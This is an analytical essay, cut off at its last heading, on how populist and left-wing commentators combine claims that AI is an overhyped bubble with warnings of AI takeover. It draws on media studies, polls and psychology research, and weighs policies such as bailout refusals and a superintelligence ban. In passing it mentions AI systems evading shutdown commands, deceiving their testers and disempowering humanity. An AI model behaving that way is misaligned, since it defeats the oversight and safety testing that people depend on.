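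Eco also warned that his features contradict one another and appear in other kinds of despotism and fanaticism, though he thought fascism could form around any one of them. So the remark can't settle whether anyone is a fascist. It is more useful as a warning about misjudging opponents, because Eco thought fascist governments lose wars by being unable to measure the enemy's strength. Populists who expect OpenAI to collapse by itself have a reason to wait, while those who expect it to take over soon have a reason to act immediately. Those who switch between the two beliefs from one broadcast to the next will find it hard to do either well.

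Poulos's scapegoat theory would explain why people can believe incompatible charges against AI. He argues that the 2008 financial crisis and then the COVID lockdowns wrecked many Americans' hopes before AI became powerful, and that people now attack AI because they feel able to fight it, unlike their own downward mobility. He offers no data. Old anger about bailouts plausibly makes people quicker to believe Horowitz, but the word "scapegoat" implies that the accused is innocent, and OpenAI did ask for public money.

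A shared villain also explains Beck's position poorly. He accepted Marc Andreessen's claim that AGI had arrived, and on 5 June he defended data centers by asking listeners how they would feel about their grandchildren living "under the thumb" of an all-powerful Chinese AI. He presented Beijing as the danger and American executives as the defense against it. Berger reports in *Right-wing media are fracturing over widespread backlash to data centers* that the investor Kevin O'Leary went further, describing local opponents of his Utah data center as proxies for the Chinese government. Fox News later apologized on air for the claim.

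*War Room* also carries a rival view. Wynton Hall of Breitbart has argued on its broadcasts that people who spread fear of job losses are using it to promote redistribution, or taxing the winners to support everyone else. Hall and Horowitz both suspect that somebody is using AI to get at taxpayers' money, but Horowitz thinks it will go to OpenAI, while Hall thinks it will go to new welfare programs.

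Hall's argument is about motives, but a fear that is useful to socialists can still be correct. Some people on the right have already reached the conclusion he warns against. On 11 June 2026 the podcaster Megyn Kelly, who also talks about AI's "existential threat", said that the public "should have a piece of it" because their children would have no jobs.

### What happened that week

The threat claim tends to appear after news about AI's capabilities or risks, and the hype claim after news about its finances. Beck's countdown to superintelligence came three days after xAI unveiled Grok 4. Tegmark's *War Room* interview aired the day *TIME* covered an open letter calling for limits on AI. Bannon gave his storm warning the day after OpenAI's finance chief asked for a backstop, and Horowitz's column appeared later that month.

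Commentators outside the populist right reacted to the backstop remark in the same way. On 10 November Fortune quoted Scott Galloway, a business professor and podcaster, who took the possible bailout as a sign that OpenAI had no workable plan to finance itself. By 23 November OPB described worries about a bubble as bigger than ever. In 2026 Altman's remark about the singularity prompted Beck's August broadcast, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic led to two conservative articles within about a week.

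That explanation is incomplete, because the two claims overlap in time instead of alternating. Rickards's column denying superintelligence was circulating by 6 July 2025, six days before Beck's countdown appeared. In June 2026, Beck declared that AGI was here and Horowitz made his harshest charge of fraud. SpaceX, which owns xAI, sold shares to the public that month, which may have encouraged both. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, the progressive critic Nathalie Maréchal (2026) writes that a major part of the company's pitch to investors was the claim that AGI or superintelligence was close. Such a pitch gives Horowitz and Beck something to talk about at the same time.

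News events explain the timing of the commentary fairly well, but they don't determine what commentators say. For example, when AI shares fell in November 2026, a Hot Air writer blamed Democrats rather than treating the fall as a bubble bursting.

### The left's version

Left-wing commentary contains much the same mixture, which Dan Kagan-Kans called "practically Cubist" in *The left is missing out on AI* (Transformer, February 2026). He quotes left-wing writers who call AI a con, or "spicy autocomplete" in the words of the novelist Cory Doctorow, and who also say that bosses will use it to replace workers.

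Kagan-Kans is a little unfair to Doctorow, who says that bosses who believe the AI salesmen are firing good workers and replacing them with software that doesn't work. Those workers lose their jobs whether or not the software works. In Joe Allen's temple, too, the harm comes from people who believe in the machine. Kagan-Kans's criticism of the magazine *n+1* is stronger. In the fall of 2025, it predicted that the bubble would burst and that AI's improvement "will stall". By his account, three much better models came out within weeks. Rickards, on the right, had made the same mistaken forecast.

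Kagan-Kans thinks almost everyone on the right, including Bannon's wing, agrees that AI is not fake. That is true of Bannon and Beck but not of Rickards. One of Kagan-Kans's examples of conservative good sense is American Affairs, which has described AI as a possible "force multiplier" for human intelligence. That February, the journal also ran Hubert Horan's long argument that the industry is a bubble. The two articles don't contradict each other.

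Both claims also appear on the left. Senator Bernie Sanders warns that superintelligence could threaten the human race, and Matthew Scherer criticizes him for it by name in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*. Scherer is a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. He says that any AI crisis will come from people overestimating the technology, and complains that Sanders's report on job losses took its headline figure of 97 million from an analysis by ChatGPT. Unlike Horowitz's column, Scherer's piece tells readers that the two claims are in dispute and who is on the other side.

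His best argument is that a crash could happen even if AI does transform the economy, because the transformation might take longer than lenders assumed. Technology companies expected to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, up from $410 billion the year before, and many of the loans behind the data centers come due within a few years. This version of the valuation claim is more careful than Horowitz's because it identifies what would set off the crash.

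Scherer's claim about what AI can do is weaker. He says that language models only predict what the user expects to hear, so nobody can ever remove their errors, and he cites a 2025 study in which AI slowed programmers down by 19%. But the machine-checked proofs of late 2026 show that language models can produce reliable work when something else checks it. His argument about loans doesn't depend on this claim. He also believes that talk of an apocalypse distracts politicians from the bubble. That may be true of senators, but Bannon talked about both in one speech.

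Maréchal comes close to Allen's position from the other side of politics. She calls the promise of superintelligence "speculative hype" and compares its believers to a cult. Allen, who feared a "cyborg theocracy", had made the same comparison two years earlier. Maréchal fears "technofascism" and warns that these believers are rich enough to dismantle democratic institutions in the name of superintelligence.

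Poulos also noticed the resemblance. He writes that left-wing critics speak of justice and right-wing critics of stolen souls, but both say AI uniquely threatens our humanity. Two writers on or near the left admit to some confusion. A New York Times columnist, in *The left need sharper AI politics*, found left-wing discussion of AI "in search of a consistent theme". The progressive writer Catherine Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, mentions thoughtful rebuttals to Kagan-Kans but agrees that her side needs "to get our story straight".

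So the right isn't alone in carrying both claims, though the two sides may differ in what they fear. The left-wing writers quoted here, apart from Sanders, mostly fear what employers and billionaires will do with AI, while Beck and Bannon also fear the AI itself.

### What researchers have counted

None of the available content analyses measures both claims in the same outlets, so nobody can say whether populist sites combine them more often than other sites do. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (August 2026) says that large-scale research on how people talk about AI "remains relatively small". It also describes an earlier scheme that sorted AI news into four narratives: existential risk, enthusiasm for faster progress, immediate harms to society, and a balance of risks. Horowitz's column does not clearly fit any of the four.

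The closest evidence comes from *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which used a language model to sort the AI harms described in about 7,900 articles into seven categories. The articles came from 69 American news sites and were published between January 2022 and October 2024. The study took each site's political leaning from a fact-checking organization's ratings. In stories about AI safety, left-rated sites concentrated on systems that fail or lack ability, while right-rated sites concentrated on systems capable of mass harm or extinction. This matches the contrast between Doctorow and Beck.

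The contrast rests on quoted examples. The study's safety category covers both AI too weak to rely on and AI strong enough to be dangerous, so its percentages don't separate the capability claim from the takeover warning. The right-rated sample is also small, at roughly 460 articles. Five sites, led by Hot Air, supplied 430 of them, and neither Blaze Media nor Breitbart was among the five. The most common worry on right-rated sites was misuse, which appeared in 43% of their articles, often as a complaint that somebody would use AI against conservatives.

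An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), did count existential risk separately, though it had no category for an AI bubble. It examined 16,312 articles from 27 countries and found existential risk in 9.1% of right-rated coverage and 6.8% of left-rated coverage. The gap is modest, and the language model's labels agreed only moderately with those of human coders overall. The researchers also excluded sites rated as questionable or conspiratorial, which may have removed some populist outlets.

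Before ChatGPT, liberal-leaning outlets covered AI more negatively than conservative ones, according to a study of 7,840 articles from May 2019 to May 2021. The study, covered in PsyPost's *Liberal media outlets display a higher aversion to artificial intelligence* (2023), compared the positive and negative words in each article. But its conservative sources included the Wall Street Journal and, according to Virginia Tech's *How certain media talk about AI* (2023), the New York Post, and neither newspaper represents the populists who listen to Bannon. A count of emotional words also can't distinguish fear of a market crash from fear of AI itself.

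*Disappointment or hype?* (2026) examined hype in three prominent American dailies. Their AI coverage was mostly cautious and focused on everyday uses, but its tone was more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or vendors. The study included no partisan outlets.

Some of the negative coverage of AI may have little to do with AI. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used language models to extract the moral of 8,924 AI stories from 12 news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, and compared their tone with that of 4,000 other stories. North American outlets were 15 percentage points more likely to draw a cautionary lesson about AI, but adjusting for the generally negative tone of North American news reduced the gap to 5 points. About 33% of North American stories on AI were negative, compared with 41% of those on other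 topics.

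## How audiences hold both beliefs

A *War Room* listener who heard Max Tegmark in October 2025, and then followed the plug for James Rickards to his columns, encountered two experts whose views on superintelligence can't both be right. The listener could side with one of them, ignore both, or keep agreeing with both. Broadcasters don't control which of these happens. Psychologists have argued for more than a decade about how often people accept contradictory claims, but mostly about conspiracy theories surrounding Princess Diana's death.

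### Princess Diana, murdered and alive

*Dead and Alive* (Wood, Douglas and Sutton, 2012) surveyed 137 psychology students at a British university, who rated 17 statements about conspiracy theories from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Three statements gave incompatible accounts of Princess Diana's death: a rogue cell in the secret service killed her, business enemies of the al-Fayed family killed her, or she faked her own death.

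Students who gave one conspiracy theory about Diana's death a higher rating tended to rate its rivals higher too, even though the theories contradict each other. A correlation runs from −1, when two ratings always move in opposite directions, through 0, when they are unrelated, to 1, when they always move together. It was 0.61 between the two murder theories, and 0.25 between murder by business enemies and a faked death. Those who blamed rogue agents tended strongly to reject the statement that Diana died by accident, so the students weren't just agreeing with everything.

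The same researchers then looked for a reason. In the weeks after American forces killed Osama bin Laden in May 2011, they asked 102 students to rate the claim that he was still alive and the claim that he had already been dead when the raid took place. The two ratings were again positively correlated, though weakly, at 0.21. The students also rated a statement that the Obama administration was hiding something about the raid. When Wood and colleagues controlled for that suspicion, the link between the two theories disappeared. The ratings had risen together because distrust of the government made both theories seem more plausible, rather than because belief in one supported belief in the other.

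Other researchers often cited this work as proof that conspiracy theorists believe contradictions, but the averages should have made them more careful. On a scale from 1 to 6, the students rated "still alive" 3.05 and "already dead" 3.19, so the typical student leaned slightly against each. The theory that Diana faked her death averaged 1.52 out of 7, and a study can't show much about a theory's believers when hardly anyone in its sample believes it. In *Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Beliefs Systems*, the philosopher Kurtis Hagen (2018) complained that two of the three researchers had since recognized problems with a related theory of the conspiracist mind but not with their own study.

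Belief in two rival theories can be positively correlated even if nobody agrees with both. Suppose 100 people rate their agreement, from 1 to 5, with the theories that a death was murder and that it was faked. Eighty believe the official story and give both theories a 1. Ten prefer the murder theory, giving it a 4 and the faked death a 2, and the other ten do the reverse. The correlation is about 0.52 across all 100 people, but −1 among the 20 doubters.

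*Just Dead, Not Alive* (van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern in real data from four studies of 7,641 adults in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. The studies covered 28 sets of contradictory theories and also measured belief in the official account. The correlation between beliefs in contradictory theories was 0.40 overall, 0.43 among people who accepted the official account, and −0.13 among those who rejected it. When the theories disagreed about whether somebody was dead or alive, the correlation among those who rejected the official account fell to −0.25. British participants who rejected the official account of Diana's death favoured one theory over the other, rating murder by the government 3.68 out of 5 on average and a faked death 1.31.

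The Dutch study, by far the largest, gave messier results. Among participants who rejected the official account of climate change, belief that it isn't happening rose with belief that it is happening but humans aren't the cause (0.33). People who were unsure about an official story also tended to rate the two alternatives to it alike, but van Prooijen and colleagues note that this may only mean they were equally unsure about both. People who believe both sides of a contradiction "do exist, but they are the exceptions, not the rule," van Prooijen said, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Conspiracy Theorists May Not Always Think Rationally*.

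### What carries over to AI

Much of this research doesn't apply to AI, because most of the paired claims are compatible and no special psychological explanation is needed for why people believe both.

The finding about distrust probably applies to AI, since the same executives are the villains in both stories, but so does van Prooijen's warning. If a survey found that people who believed more strongly in an AI bubble also feared an AI takeover more, the correlation might come largely from contented people who think AI companies are worth their price and their products are safe. It wouldn't show that Bannon's listeners had accepted both of his messages.

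The conflict between Rickards and Tegmark is the closest AI example to a dead-or-alive case, and most people who notice it will presumably choose a side. The Dutch climate result suggests when people might not. "It isn't happening" and "it's happening, but we aren't the cause" contradict each other, but both are reasons to oppose the same climate policies. Similarly, "AI barely works" and "AI will enslave us" are both reasons to oppose the same data center, so someone who mainly wants to stop it may never need to decide between them. This is a guess that nobody seems to have tested.

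*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) argues that experts' views on AI vary along many separate lines, including whether AI will soon do most paid work and whether companies profit from talk of extinction. It disputes the stereotype of two camps, one that dismisses the hype and cares about present harms such as biased software, and one that believes the hype and fears extinction. A populist who thinks AI shares are overpriced but still fears the technology fits neither camp.

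### Whether one fear crowds out another

A listener might also have a limited capacity for worry. Critics of extinction warnings have long said that such warnings distract people from the harm AI does now. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, another read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

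The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. In the second, people who read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That looks like distraction, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after the researchers corrected for multiple tests, and it didn't recur among the 4,800 Americans in the third experiment. The title's "do not distract" is therefore slightly too strong, though the experiments don't reliably support the critics. Participants in the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophic ones, whichever headlines they had read.

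Hoes and Gilardi didn't test a message that AI is hype, and their result doesn't easily apply to one. Extinction and software bias are both harms that working AI could cause, so a headline about one can make the other more believable. The claim that AI is less capable than advertised instead gives people a reason to fear superintelligence less. Horowitz's complaint about debt could leave that fear unchanged. An experiment would have to test these two messages separately, ideally in Bannon's voice and with his listeners, who may not respond to him as strangers respond to a headline.

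The experiments were also about individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Matthew Scherer's complaint that talk of an apocalypse distracts politicians from the bubble is about this kind of attention. A voter can worry about both without worrying less about either, but a Senate committee that holds a hearing on one has less time for the other.

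### What Americans tell pollsters

Whether Americans seem to think AI is a bubble depends heavily on what they are asked. In February 2026, 54% told YouGov (2026) that companies were investing too much in AI, while 22% thought the amount was right and 4% thought it was too low. Yet Verasight's *74% of Americans expect the AI boom to continue* (2026) reported that only 15% of 1,000 adults surveyed around New Year expected the boom to crash during the year. Professional investors were less likely than the public to think companies were overspending. Axios' *Investors are falling out of love with AI* (2026) reported that a record 35% of fund managers in a Bank of America survey said companies were spending too much.

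The 54% is a poor measure of support for the valuation claim, because people can say "too much" if they think the money will be wasted or if they think it will fund something terrible. A convinced believer in the takeover warning would surely give that answer. The capability claim may be less popular. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected, which people don't usually say about a technology they think has stalled.

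Polls on extinction vary even more. In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 adults told Yahoo/YouGov (2025) that AI was very or somewhat likely to destroy humanity at some point. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that only 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought extinction from AI was likely, in a survey that finished in June 2026. The share of people who expect extinction probably didn't halve in eight months. The two surveys drew on different populations, and the Yahoo/YouGov answers add up to 100% without a "not sure", so people with no real opinion had to choose between likely and unlikely. An earlier YouGov survey had found that fear of extinction rose after March 2025, even as fewer people expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry.

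Extinction isn't a pressing fear for most people. Marketers at the Seismic Foundation, which works on AI safety, found that the public ranks it last among worries about AI, behind job losses and damage to human relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

Republicans are, if anything, calmer about AI than Democrats. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found almost no difference in October 2025, when 84% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats saw AI as at least somewhat risky for society. But 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans told YouGov they were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race. In May 2026, Axios (2026) reported that 44% of Republicans had grown more positive about AI over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats, and suggested that Trump's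 enthusiasm may have reassured some of his party. Republicans are also the most likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, according to Gallup (2026), although only 27% of all Americans have at least some trust in them. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats now doubt the government's ability to regulate AI more than Republicans do.

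These figures don't closely match the views expressed on *War Room*, perhaps partly because a breakdown by party groups Bannon's listeners with David Sacks's.

### How many people hold both

The number of people who hold each of two views sets only loose limits on how many hold both. Suppose that, out of 100 people, 60 think AI is a bubble and 55 think it threatens humanity. At least 15 people must hold both views, because only 40 of the 55 who see a threat can come from outside the group that believes in the bubble. At most 55 hold both, which happens if everyone who sees a threat also believes in the bubble. Any number in between fits the same two totals, and if the totals add up to less than 100, the overlap could be zero.

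The same arithmetic works on the real polls:

| Pair of answers | Totals | Smallest overlap | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will likely never surpass human intelligence; AI will likely become too advanced to control | 61%, 63% | 24% | 61% |
| AI will likely never surpass human intelligence; AI will likely destroy humanity | 61%, 53% | 14% | 53% |
| "Very likely" never to surpass human intelligence; "very likely" too advanced to control | 22%, 25% | 0% | 22% |
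| Companies invest too much in AI; AI will likely destroy humanity (Yahoo/YouGov) | 54%, 53% | 7% | 53% |
| Companies invest too much in AI; extinction from AI is likely (Jain) | 54%, 27% | 0% | 27% |

The top three rows come from one sample, so those limits apply to the same group of people. At least 24% of adults in the Yahoo/YouGov survey said both that AI would probably never surpass human intelligence and that it would probably become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. These answers can be consistent, even though the people who gave them look like the confused listeners that critics of populist media have in mind. A machine can be hard to control without being smarter than people, and many respondents said only "somewhat likely", which some people will say about two outcomes they consider toss-ups. There may be no one who said "very likely" to both.

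The bottom two rows combine different samples from different months, so they are only a rough guide. Depending on the extinction poll used, the share of Americans who think companies overinvest in AI and also expect it to wipe out humanity could be anywhere from zero to just over half. None of these polls asked the same people about both a bubble and extinction and reported the overlap, and no published poll seems to have done so.

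It would be easy to measure how many people hold both beliefs, as Jain's survey shows with a different pair of questions. In that survey, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, and only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. From those totals alone, the share who thought extinction likely but didn't name AI could have been anywhere from 21% to 27%. Jain counted, and it was 25%. Only about 2% of voters therefore both expect extinction and treat AI as a top issue, which gives politicians few such voters to court.

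### Judging a speaker who says both

None of this research measures what listeners think of the person talking. Hoes and Gilardi used headlines with no host attached, and the students in the Diana study rated theories rather than the people promoting them. There is comparatively little research even on the simpler question of how audiences change their minds after hearing arguments about extinction, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Its own survey covered the audience at a Harvard book talk, which probably included few of Bannon's regular listeners.

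Wood and colleagues mention an older theory, the psychologist Fritz Heider's account of "balance", in which people like a new product more when a celebrity they admire endorses it and less when they dislike the celebrity. If claims about AI work the same way, Bannon's admirers will accept both his warning about the economy and his talk of a demon, his critics will reject both, and hardly anyone will check whether the two are consistent.

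A fair test would split listeners into three groups. One would hear only a host's warning of an AI takeover, one would hear him predict a market crash first, and one would hear him call chatbots useless first. Listeners who care about logic should mark him down only for calling chatbots useless, because only that claim conflicts with the warning. If they also mark him down for predicting a crash, then they penalize even a consistent commentator for giving both messages.

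View counts can't replace such a test, because they are good evidence of what people click on but almost none of what people believe afterward. According to the Inquirer, Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told fellow creators that one of his videos had flopped until he changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title, after which it drew 10 million views.

The YouTube host Hank Green, who has made a paid video with an AI safety group, is more open about the conflict than *War Room* was. His viewers know that his guests disagree and which way he leans. He has interviewed critics of AI hype and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that predicts extinction. In a statement, Green said he takes all these views seriously but leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

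## Which policies each claim supports

People who disagree about AI can still vote the same way on a bill. Someone who expects OpenAI to fail and someone who expects it to build something dangerous have equal reason to oppose a federal loan guarantee for the company. Other measures make sense to only one of them.

The table treats each claim separately. A "no" means that someone who held only that claim would have no particular reason to support the measure.

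| Measure | Valuation claim alone | Capability claim alone | Takeover warning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing bailouts | Yes: taxpayers would pay for overpriced assets | Yes: products that don't work can't repay the money | Usually: public money would pay for more powerful models |
| Limiting data centers | Yes: less borrowed money is at risk | Yes: the power and land could go to something useful | Yes: developers need them to train bigger models |
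| Keeping state AI laws | No | Yes, where the laws cover faulty products | Yes, until Congress passes something stronger |
| Liability and safety testing | No: honest accounts would help more | Yes: unreliable products hurt people | Testing, yes; liability less so, since nobody can sue after a takeover |
| Banning superintelligence | No | No | Yes |
| Chip export controls | No: they cost American companies sales | No: weak AI is no great prize for China | Yes, if they slow dangerous projects |
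| Agreement with China | No | No | Yes: a ban in one country leaves others free to build |

Someone who thinks chatbots are worthless should not mind China wasting money on them. So a populist who doubts AI's abilities but wants chip controls probably has another reason, such as general hostility to Beijing. Chip controls can also work against an agreement to limit AI in both countries, because people who want the controls so that America can win the race have little reason to accept such a limit.

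The race with China also comes up in fights over preemption, a federal law or order that stops states from enforcing their own AI rules. Senator Ted Cruz and President Trump both defended preemption as a way to beat China. A capability skeptic can argue that the race isn't worth winning, and Max Tegmark argues that nobody would win it. Either argument supports keeping the state laws.

Limits on data centers attract the widest support, but for reasons that lead to different rules. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would stop new construction until Congress passes protections against AI's dangers. The AI Now Institute's *Protect the Public from AI Data Center-Fueled Economic Collapse* argues for limits on financial grounds, warning that losses could spread to pension funds and life insurance. A company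 could meet the financial objection by paying for its buildings in cash, and could satisfy angry neighbors by building elsewhere, but neither step would reassure people who fear the AI that will be trained there.

The two claims also support different kinds of tests. In September 2025 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill to make the Department of Energy test the most powerful models, with fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that don't comply, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The results would help Congress consider stronger steps if AI approached superintelligence, according to the bill tracker LegisTrack. Someone who thinks AI barely works could support the bill because a test can expose a product that falls short of its advertising. That person would want to know, for example, whether a model gives correct medical advice, while someone who fears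 a takeover would want to know whether it can deceive its testers.

### Refusing a rescue

Daniel Horowitz complained in his Blaze Media column that "taxpayers absorb the risk while private firms pocket the reward." Matthew Scherer, writing from the left, makes much the same complaint in the Open Markets Institute's spring 2026 report, *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, and proposes that the government let failing AI companies go bankrupt. Under Chapter 11, a company keeps operating while it restructures its debts under a court's protection. That process is too slow for a big bank, whose depositors need their money at once, but companies like Nvidia don't hold people's deposits.

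Scherer would instead spend public money on retirees, insurance policyholders and households whose utilities borrowed heavily to supply data centers. He would also stop companies from inflating one another's earnings through circular deals, and close the loopholes that let them hide debt in shell companies.

He defines bailouts more broadly than most people do. Following the legal scholar Cheryl Block, he distinguishes overt bailouts, such as loan guarantees, from covert ones, such as tax relief or permission for a merger regulators would normally block. He would therefore forbid the technology giants to buy OpenAI or Anthropic cheaply after a crash. In *The AI bubble could burst*, an article he co-wrote for the Boston Globe, Scherer also wants a commitment, made before any crash, to refuse bailouts. An early commitment matters because lenders who expect a rescue lend more freely.

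Someone who fears superintelligence can support nearly all of these policies. A loan guarantee would help a company borrow money to buy chips, and more chips would let its engineers train a more powerful model sooner. Refusing the guarantee slows that process whether or not the company's shares are overvalued.

The two sides need different answers if the AI industry says after a crash, as Scherer expects, that America must rescue it to beat China. Scherer's answer is that chatbots and related systems make too many errors for the military to trust. He cites Army War College strategists who concluded from war games that relying on AI agents gives the Army "a glass jaw". People who expect AI to overpower governments can't use that answer, because such a strong technology makes losing to China sound worse and a rescue sound more like national defense. They need Tegmark's answer instead. Glenn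 Beck wants to keep China from controlling the outcome, so he might end up supporting a rescue that Horowitz would hate.

They might also disagree about what should happen to a bankrupt company's models. A court could sell the models to repay creditors, and one model might be very good at breaking into computer systems. Scherer worries that a very large company would buy the bankrupt one and gain market power. A safety advocate would worry more about whether the buyer could protect the model from theft, and might prefer a very large company with strong security to a small bidder. She might even want the government to take custody at public expense, which Scherer would probably call a bailout.

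### Banning what may be impossible

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* summarizes the bill that Sanders and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced in September 2026. It defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or that developers could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Because AI that only matches people meets the definition, the ban would include AGI. Beck told listeners in June that AGI had arrived. If he was right, the bill would outlaw products already on sale.

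The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet department had written safety rules. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that developers would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The United States would also pursue international agreements and export controls.

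Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in the libertarian magazine, shows how broad the bill's full text is. The bill would prohibit any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. In September the sponsors said that current models can automate research, so by their own description the bill would ban leading systems that exist today.

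Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible would expect the ban itself to protect nobody, since nobody could break it. But the pause, the approval process and the list of traits would bind real companies, and a skeptic who dislikes those companies might back the bill for that reason. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, could appeal to such skeptics because it presents the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs".

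Skeptics also have a reason not to support a ban on superintelligence, since it would concede that an AI transformation is imminent. Scherer argues that politicians who accept this premise narrow the debate to conclusions that favor the industry. He suspects that Sanders sees an alliance of convenience with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because both want to halt data-center construction.

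Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry's promises, takes a middle position in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, and wants a federal AI agency, but he opposes a permanent American ban because he thinks it would leave the country behind. He prefers wording from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute that would let companies build more capable systems once they had shown an independent authority, with high assurance, that they could control them. Skeptics have more reason to support this wording than the ban, because they can do so without agreeing that superintelligence is coming, and the safeguard would already be in place if they turned out to be wrong.

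Supporters' motives would matter once bargaining began. Someone who backed the bill to restrain companies would trade the ban on superintelligence for tougher limits on data centers, while someone who feared a takeover would give up almost anything else to keep the ban. Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" against AI that improves itself, which he thinks might attract Republicans. Dropping the new department would probably help with conservatives. The Patriot Post's *Sanders Wants to Criminalize AI* (2026), for instance, treats the senator's plan as an excuse for more government control. But a skinny bill would keep the part that capability skeptics care about least.

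### If AI shares crash and AI keeps improving

Suppose these people formed a coalition to limit advanced AI, and AI shares then crashed while the technology kept improving, as happened on a smaller scale in the autumn of 2026. Horowitz would have been right about prices and would have good reason to stay in the coalition until Congress voted on a rescue. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026), Scherer predicts that Congress would have to decide on a rescue. He estimates the debt behind the AI boom at more than $1 trillion and thinks the Treasury and the Federal Reserve could delay the damage for a year or two at most. After the vote, little in Horowitz's argument would keep him interested in testing models for dangerous behavior.

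Steve Bannon would have the least reason to leave a coalition against AI bailouts and superintelligence, because he has warned about both bailouts and the technology itself. Joe Allen could stay too, since he distrusts the companies whether or not their predictions come true. Glenn Beck would still fear the technology, but he might support a bailout because of the race with China. James Rickards could join a campaign against bailouts but would have no reason to join one against superintelligence unless he came to think it was possible.

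Some people who fear a takeover might welcome such a crash because it would cut computing budgets and delay AI development. The LessWrong commenter projects 200 to 400 times as much computing power by about 2031, which is close to tripling every year for five years (a factor of 243). If a crash cut the 2031 figure by two-thirds, the commenter's upper guess, developers would have a third of the computing power they had expected, putting them roughly one year behind.

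A year could be valuable if the companies spent it on the better security Paul Christiano wants, but a crash wouldn't make them do that. Engineers could keep improving algorithms with the chips they had, and a company short of cash might cut safety research before it cut products it could sell.

The crash could also discredit the warning. Many people would wrongly conclude that AI had been hype all along, and a politician who wanted to ban superintelligence would seem to be worrying about a fad that had passed.

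Or it could drive the companies toward the state. Scherer believes this has already started. By his account, after the outcry over OpenAI's backstop remark, the industry used the Iran war to seek federal money more openly. The Pentagon could buy chips and data centers that would otherwise lose their value in a crash, which he objects to as a covert bailout. Someone who fears a takeover has further reasons to object, because a company that the military depends on is harder to pause, and its riskiest work may become secret. A year's delay would not be worth it if fewer outsiders could then see what the developers were doing.

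Asad Ramzanali, who wrote *After the AI Crash*, is more hopeful. He told Hendrix (2026), in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, that lawmakers should prepare now instead of hastily writing weak policies in a crisis. A crash might then give them a chance to reform the technology industry. In an interview with Washington Monthly, he distinguished a bust that stays mostly within the AI sector from one that damages the whole economy, which would put far more pressure on politicians to rescue somebody. A crash that began elsewhere, for instance with a war or tariffs, would do the same. Scherer calls this a "lucky recession" for AI companies because they could claim to be innocent victims.

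### If AI stalls

If shares crashed because AI had stopped improving, Rickards would look wise, at least for a while. Horowitz could claim victory and turn to other subjects once Congress refused a bailout. Beck's forecasts would have failed, so he would have to postpone them or find another subject. Bannon could still talk about bailouts and billionaires, but he would have less reason to spend effort on testing or a ban.

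Some religious and cultural critics, such as Rachel Bovard and Conti, would have more reason than Beck to keep working with safety advocates, because they already object to today's chatbots. The two groups could still cooperate on rules for existing products, though those rules might do little about catastrophic risk.

A stall in AI progress would be a sensible time to pass a conditional rule like Aguirre's. Companies would lose less by accepting limits on systems they couldn't yet build, and the rule would be in force if progress resumed. But hardly anyone would care enough to pass it, and safety advocates would have to explain why a technology that had just fallen short of expectations still needed a law.

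### If AI breaks through

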